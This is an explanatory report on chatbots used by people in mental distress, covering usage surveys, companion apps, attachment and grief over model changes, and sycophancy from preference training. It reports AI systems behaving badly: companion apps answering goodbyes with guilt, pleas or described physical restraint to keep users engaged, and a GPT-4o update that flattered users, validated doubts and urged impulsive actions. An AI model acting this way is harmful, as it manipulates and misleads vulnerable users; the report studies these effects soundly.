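# Chatbots and users in mental distress: emotional design, harm and oversight

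## Who turns to chatbots in distress, and what kinds of chatbot they use

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with its user in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing to generate text. People use them for tasks as varied as programming and finding recipes, and many also tell them about loneliness, grief, suicidal thoughts and beliefs that a doctor would call delusional. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes chatbots as serving in practice as mental health support for millions of people, without the clinical validation, shared standards or oversight that this role requires.

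People confided in software long before it could converse well. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published an account of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and filled in a stock template, so if a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users often attributed human qualities to the program. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. This is the earliest well-known record of someone confiding in what they knew was a program.

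### Three kinds of chatbot

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for any task. They earn money from subscriptions, from businesses that pay to build on the underlying model, and in some cases from advertising. The developers run their own safety tests before release. OpenAI's standard tests for ChatGPT already covered suicide and self-harm, but the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests for future models only in 2025, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

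Replika and Character.AI are companion chatbots, which their makers sell as a friend, partner or character to talk to. The makers earn most of their income from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, so they do best when users return often. Makers that promise company rather than treatment have generally not needed to run a clinical trial first. In practice, companion chatbots and mental health chatbots overlap. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey study from Syracuse University, lists Replika among products that companies explicitly market for mental health support.

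A purpose-built mental-health chatbot is designed to deliver psychological support or a form of therapy. Saltz and Leibowicz name Woebot, Wysa and Noah AI as examples. Employers, insurers and health services often pay for these products. Some developers have run randomised trials, while others have little evidence that their products work. Whether a product needs a regulator's clearance depends on whether the law treats it as a wellness aid or a medical device. Early products, including Woebot, relied mainly on replies that people had written in advance, which limited both what could go wrong and how well the program could follow an unexpected remark.

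### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary writing, then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the document. A reply sounds warm because this training made warm words probable at that point. No clinician reads the user's message before the reply goes out.

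The company behind a chatbot places written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message in the text that goes into the model. The user normally does not see them. The company may instruct the model to keep its answers short, give a crisis-line number whenever suicide comes up, or speak as a devoted boyfriend. The same model can therefore power a homework helper and a romantic companion with little changed beyond the instructions.

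The model retains nothing between messages, so the software sends it the conversation so far at each turn. With a conversation memory, the software also stores notes or excerpts from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones. The chatbot can then ask about a divorce the user mentioned weeks before.

### Clinical terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. A person with passive ideation wishes to be dead but does not intend to act. Active ideation can lead to planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move in both directions along this range, sometimes within a single conversation, and that nobody can predict with certainty who will attempt suicide. Clinicians treat self-injury without suicidal intent as a distinct behaviour, although it raises the risk of later suicide.

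A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence, such as the belief that aircraft are inserting thoughts into one's head. Delusions are a main sign of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and unusually high energy, typically lasting a week or longer. A person with mania may sleep very little, talk fast, spend recklessly and feel destined for some great task. Mania occurs mainly in bipolar disorder and can involve delusions.

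Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort so much that it displaces other people or daily life. It is not a diagnosis. Someone who chats every evening but still sees friends and gets to work would not fit the description.

### How many adults seek emotional support from chatbots

In recent surveys, the share of American adults who turn to chatbots in distress ranges from a tenth to more than half, mostly because the surveys differ in wording and sampling.

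The lowest figure, and one of the best founded, comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so this is roughly one in five chatbot users. According to The Next Web, 4% of those surveyed reported using chatbots for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. A RAND study reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from chatbots, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

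KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, asked more broadly whether adults had got any mental health information or advice from AI in the past year, and 16% said they had. The poll included 1,343 people and ran between late February and early March, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. Someone who once looked up the symptoms of a panic attack would count towards KFF's figure but probably not Pew's.

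*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classes 27% of the 4,031 internet-using adults in a May 2026 Elon University survey as "companion users". This much-quoted figure covers many social uses of AI. Of the companion users, 66% had used AI for entertainment, but only 32% had used it to discuss feelings and 20% for loneliness. The 32% who discussed feelings amount to about 9% of internet users, very close to Pew's result. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the survey, also found that half of the companion users agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which would put the share of internet users nearer 14%.

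The highest figures deserve less weight. In the Syracuse study, 35% of 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health concerns, but the researchers recruited from a commercial online panel with an invitation about seeking help for mental health, and they warn against treating the result as nationally representative. Seven in ten respondents had ever seen a mental health professional. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports 53.6% from a George Mason University survey of 507 people in December 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding, two months later, that only about half of adults use a chatbot for any purpose. A range of 10% to 16% of American adults, or tens of millions of people, seems the most defensible.

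British figures are harder to compare with these, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes a similar mix, in which practical tasks are the most common use and many users also seek personal advice and emotional support.

The surveys agree better on who these users are, and they link distress with use. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who already used generative AI, found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. Among those in severe distress, the figure was 47.0%. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, covered the study's journal publication in November. In the Syracuse sample, 5.5% were heavy users, meaning that they used AI for their mental health every day or for long sessions on at least three days a week. Respondents who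 had thought about killing themselves in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for income, age and other differences. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether distress leads to heavy use or results from it.

Most of these users have someone else to talk to. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a September 2025 poll of 353 people, found that 74% would have another person to talk to if the chatbot disappeared, while 17% said they would have nobody.

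Even people who use AI socially mostly use general-purpose chatbots. In the Elon survey, 54% of companion users named ChatGPT as the chatbot they use most and 27% named Gemini. Only 1% named Character.AI, although 8% had tried it in the previous six months. Rainie and Husser did not list Replika or any purpose-built mental-health chatbot as a separate answer, but all the "other" answers together also came to 1%. So most emotional conversations with AI take place on products that weren't designed for them. Saltz and Leibowicz call this "off-label" support, by analogy with prescribing a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat.

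### OpenAI's estimates from conversations

Surveys depend on what people are willing to report, but OpenAI can examine the conversations themselves. In October 2025 it published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. It didn't give a user total, but the percentages can be converted into numbers of people using the figure of 800 million weekly users that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month.

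| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and ideation) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

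One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total number of people. If the rates held, every additional 100 million users would add about 70,000 people to the first row and 150,000 to each of the others.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining the signs of each problem. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and the company then searched ChatGPT's live traffic for matching conversations. Because these signs are rare, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 users in every million show a sign, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so an uncorrected count would be nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges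 the problem and says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, but it did not publish the detector's error rates alongside the estimates.

Other errors make the figures too low. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at suicidal thoughts or never type them. A weekly count also understates how many people go through a crisis in a year. OpenAI calls the numbers initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable. The current numbers are best read as an order of magnitude, from hundreds of thousands to a few million people a week on one product.

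### Why people choose a chatbot

Speed and low cost are the reasons people most often give for using chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health matters; 28% of all adults do so to get information quickly and 22% because it costs little or nothing. Fewer people use chatbots because they cannot get care at all. Among those who had used AI for health information, KFF found that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave not having a regular provider. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one.

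Those polls cover health in general, but mental health care has shortages of its own. Saltz and Leibowicz list waiting lists, distance, stigma and cost among the reasons why, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Chatbots are available at any hour. In *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025), 1,155 people at a university and 651 adults from a national sample rated chatbots higher than human therapists on affordability, but lower on emotional support and on tailoring treatment to the person. The heavy users in the Syracuse study, however, rated the two almost equally.

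Some people turn to chatbots to avoid being judged. In Pew's health survey, 18% of adults, about half of those who use chatbots for health, had used them for information they felt uncomfortable talking about. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people. Disclosing suicidal thoughts can risk more than embarrassment. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide such thoughts because they fear that a helpline or clinician will send the police or have them committed to hospital. Monteith and colleagues cite research in which some people disclosed more readily to a computer, but also research in which people put less effort into opening up to a chatbot when the service called for empathy.

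Chatbot conversations are less private than they may seem. Therapists in the United States work under federal medical-privacy law, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbot conversations have no equivalent protection. Users often cannot tell how long a company keeps their conversations or whether it trains on them. Many users seem to suspect that their privacy is limited. In Pew's survey, only 29% of people who use chatbots for health purposes said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

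Using chatbots for emotional support does not imply approval of them. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot, yet 49% of them expected harm.

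## How chatbots are made to seem emotionally present, and the attachment that follows

A user can know that a chatbot is software and still feel that someone is listening. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, review research in which people respond socially to computers that give social cues, even when they know the machine is not a person. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may therefore correct a belief without changing the feeling. Anthropomorphic design means features that encourage this response. Some come with the technology, because a model trained on human writing readily produces sentences beginning "I feel". Developers choose to add others, such as a face, a relationship status or a message that arrives while the user is at work.

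Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* that attachment gives a company users who stay and a growing record of their moods and preferences. The argument fits companion chatbots best. Makers of general-purpose chatbots have a weaker incentive to encourage attachment, because a subscriber who likes the chatbot's manner is less likely to cancel.

### Features that suggest a person

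The simplest feature is first-person talk of feelings, as when a chatbot says it missed the user or finds their news heartbreaking. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, call this simulated empathy. The user discloses something and the software returns sympathetic words, but it has no experience behind them and nothing at stake. In the research they review, people tended to rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones, although ratings could fall once people learned where the replies came from. When people could choose who would answer them, they generally preferred a human. The training that makes replies warm also encourages sycophancy, because it rewards answers that people like.

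Companion chatbots add a persona, meaning a name, a picture and a character that stays largely consistent. This consistency lets users predict how the companion will react, which helps them trust it. Replika's maker can also charge for a closer relationship, since a paid subscription lets the user make the companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, give the price as $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, with changes to the companion's looks and personality sold separately. They estimate that roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with their companion.

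Memory gives the chatbot's persona a shared past with the user. A chatbot that asks how a job interview went seems to have been thinking about it, although the software has only retrieved a note. The user feels known, and would have to start again with a competitor. Chai, a companion app, experimentally limited the visible chat history to the latest 14 days. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users objected because they revisited and resumed old conversations.

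Voice adds tone, pace and timing, which people normally read as signs of mood. Some systems also try to infer the user's emotional state from the same signals in the user's voice. Replika includes voice calls in its subscription, so the company earns from this feature directly. A large trial by MIT and OpenAI did not find that voice creates stronger attachment than text does.

A companion app can also send the first message, typically as a phone notification in the persona's name. To the user it looks like a friend getting in touch, and ignoring it can feel rude. Like any app notification, it gets the company another visit, but its appeal is more personal. This probably strengthens the user's attachment, although that is an inference from how people treat messages from friends, not a measured result.

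### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Researchers have more closely measured one feature, replies that discourage the user from leaving. Many users say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of real conversations and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes this as a moment that a company earning money from engagement is tempted to exploit.

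The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two coders classified the 1,200 replies. Guilt, pressure or a similar tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. No such tactic appeared on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%.

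In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. Others hinted at a reward for staying, such as a selfie, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

These replies came after a very short conversation, so they did not depend on a long relationship. It is less clear whether anyone intended them. On Character.AI, for example, users write many of the characters, and one scripted as a jealous boyfriend can produce clinging replies without any instruction from the company. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas said that companies may not know about particular messages, but argued that a company optimising for engagement knows in general that its models learn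 to keep people on the app.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a custom-built companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. They randomly varied Jessie's reply, and participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Average words written |
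| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Plea not to leave, because Jessie needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, applies only to the number of messages; time spent chatting rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. During much of the extra activity, people were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of participants restated their wish to go, while 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie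 hinted at something more to say, and anger explained part of the extra messages across all the tactics, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

Participants had no history with Jessie and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the exact times do not apply to someone who has used Replika for two years. But De Freitas and colleagues found, with another 1,160 people, that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and judged the company behind it. Pleas and physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The hint, which had held people longest, did no measurable damage, so customers are unlikely to push companies to drop it.

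### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A few extra minutes on an app do not amount to loneliness or emotional reliance, which take longer to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

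The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each participant a type of conversation: open-ended, on any subject; personal, with daily prompts about the participant's own life; or non-personal, with daily prompts on neutral subjects. The combinations made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

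Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. An early account of the trial, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, had linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to less dependence. It also reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. The revised paper does not support the claim that the assigned conditions caused these results, though the patterns may be worth testing in a new trial.

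The trial found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign heavy or light use, so this is a correlation. Long sessions may have left less time for friends, but lonely participants may also have chatted more, and an event such as losing a job could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use. The MIT Media Lab also reports that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who saw the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects, but warns that the study's design cannot show that these traits caused the effects.

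The null result also has limits. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot and had no group that went without one, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. It also did not test a companion chatbot with a name, a romantic role and pleas for the user to stay.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a comparison group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on social health. A sample of that size can miss modest effects, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may respond differently from people assigned to use one. Still, neither trial supports the claim that a few weeks with a chatbot makes the average person lonelier.

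### Loneliness, human-likeness and dependence

Averages may not reflect how a smaller group reacts. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like. Those who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on their relationships with other people.

Surveys find a similar link with dependence. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, questioned 666 adults in China recruited through online communities of companion users. Their measure of dependence included difficulty cutting down, distress and preferring the chatbot to offline communication. People who found their companion more human-like scored higher. They also felt more connected, capable and free to be themselves when using the chatbot, and people who reported more of these feelings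 were more dependent.

Liu and colleagues propose that human-likeness makes a chatbot better at satisfying such needs, and that people who have few other ways to satisfy them come to rely on it. A lonely user would then be at greater risk than a user with a full social life. Tian and colleagues draw on a theory that people who lack connection are more inclined to see human qualities in things that are not human. On this account, loneliness leads users to see the chatbot as a human-like companion.

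A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, can't show which of these accounts is right. Suppose a survey finds that lonely users see their companion as more human and depend on it more. They may have been lonely before they downloaded the app, or they may have become lonely after months of evenings spent on it and only then begun to see it as a person. Their survey answers would be the same either way. Statistical models that divide a correlation into steps don't solve the problem, because the researcher has to assume the order of the steps.

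In the Chinese survey, the measures of both human-likeness and dependence included feeling understood by the companion, and that overlap may explain some of the correlation. Researchers could better test the direction of cause and effect by following people from before they first use a companion, or by randomly assigning how human-like it is or how much people use it. The current evidence justifies paying attention to lonely heavy users, but it does not show that chatbots made them lonely.

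### When a companion changes or disappears

Attachment also makes users vulnerable to a company's decisions about its product. In *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2025) name two risks, ambiguous loss and dysfunctional dependence. Ambiguous loss is a family therapy term for grief over someone who is gone in one sense but still present in another, such as a parent with advanced dementia. When a company changes a companion chatbot, the app can still show the same name and face even though the personality the user knew is gone.

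Dysfunctional dependence means a person keeps using the app even after interactions that harm their mental health. De Freitas compares it to staying in an abusive relationship. Emotional reliance is broader because it includes cases where a chatbot displaces friends without the user feeling harmed.

Replika's change in February 2023 is the clearest case of ambiguous loss. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for all users without warning, and companions that had responded to users' advances now changed the subject. Users on Reddit described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

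De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems went from 4 to 63, although this was still under 1% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classed as sad, of which 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to losing the companion. Some people were grieving and not just complaining about a product, although posts on a fan forum cannot show how the typical user reacted.

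The team also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold towards them rated their expected mourning at an average of 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. Having the option to restore the old version lowered the average to 39. In a separate experiment, users who imagined that their companion had become more capable but was also in love with over 600 other people averaged 40. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people form a picture of one particular companion and grieve when an update changes so many of its familiar traits that they no longer recognise it.

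The same problem arose with a general-purpose chatbot when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours of the removal, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the old model's manner. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

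By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI kept the model available to developers, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were trying to recreate it. This loss was ambiguous too, because ChatGPT kept its name while a different model answered. Neither case is good evidence of dysfunctional dependence, because distress at losing a companion does not show that the companion had been harming the user.

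Do and colleagues examined 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of these events, they had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before with the two weeks after, using about 7.1 million posts and comments. Forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as controls. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after an event, and grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Several measures rose more when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or a form of intimacy.

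These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update. Do and colleagues included shutdowns and complete losses of access, but they included other events only if users had publicly reacted badly to them. Upset users may also post more after a change, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if no user felt worse than before.

Half of the 30 events happened for safety or regulatory reasons, as Replika's did, so a measure meant to protect users can also distress them. Companies gave adequate advance notice in only 10 cases and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only 8. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning users before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, particularly among the more attached users.

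### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

Experiments have also found benefits. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that, in his team's research, talking to an AI companion briefly each day reduced loneliness, at least temporarily. In one of these studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers attribute the benefit largely to the feeling of being heard, which anthropomorphic design also tries to produce. De Freitas also described some evidence that a companion's mere presence can make social rejection hurt less.

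A 2026 experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer to see which better reduced loneliness over repeated daily contact. The human peer reduced it more, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

These findings are compatible because the studies compare the chatbot with different things. Talking to a companion chatbot can leave someone less lonely than they were an hour earlier, yet do no more for their social life over three weeks than word games, and help less than texting a stranger. The relevant comparison depends on what the person would otherwise do. For the majority in the Verasight poll who had someone else to turn to, time with a companion may replace something better. People who have nobody may gain more from it, but they also have the most to lose if the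 company changes or withdraws the product.

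## Why chatbots agree with users, and why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Agreement is often appropriate, as when a chatbot tells a bereaved user that their sadness makes sense. But if the user also wrongly believes they caused the death, agreeing with that belief could hurt them. People in distress often express a feeling and a mistaken belief in the same sentence, so a reply meant to comfort can easily endorse both.

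### Training on human preferences

Much of this tendency probably comes from how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each reply. Finally, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

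Reward models commonly use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B, r_A and r_B are the replies' scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so if people tend to pick replies that take their side, the reward model learns to score such replies highly.

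In practice, developers combine several signals into one score. Suppose a user writes that their sister forgot their birthday and that they will never speak to her again. One reply validates the plan and another gently questions it. In this invented example, the validating reply scores 1.0 on quality and 1.5 on user approval, while the challenging reply scores 1.3 and 0.5. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

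- validating reply: 1.5w + 1.0(1 − w) = 1.0 + 0.5w
- challenging reply: 0.5w + 1.3(1 − w) = 1.3 − 0.8w

The validating reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. At a weight of 0.2, the challenging reply scores 1.14 and the validating reply 1.10, but at 0.3 the challenging reply scores 1.06 and the validating reply 1.15. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic without intending to, by giving slightly more weight to what users like.

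The final stage of training can make a chatbot strongly favour a reply that people only slightly prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of this training. It multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a weight of 0.3, the validating reply scores 0.09 higher than the other, so people would choose it only 52% of the time. But if the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, training with a β of 20 (also an invented figure) would make it give the validating one 86% of the time.

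### How much people prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons of replies and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Researchers at Meta have since found a weaker and more uneven preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons of replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and they often favoured agreement where the user was right. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap reached 23.4 points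 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differing values, annotators chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often, by 2.3 points. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy by changing who compares replies and what they ask those people to judge.

A preference for agreement that is weak on average can still increase sycophancy on particular questions. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the user. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger sets of candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

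Developers also use language models in place of human judges, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a grading guide for "supportiveness". The guide rewarded replies that validated the user's views, although the request had not mentioned agreement. They trained a small model with guides for 20 such values, and it wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. The gap is modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

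### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the invented example above, this would be a rise in w.

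The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measures users' approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning.

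OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this a primary focus.

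### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether a warmer manner alone makes a model less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They instructed it to preserve every fact but add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings (the instructions are reproduced in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

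They then compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals answered 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.

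The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. All but the smallest also matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem.

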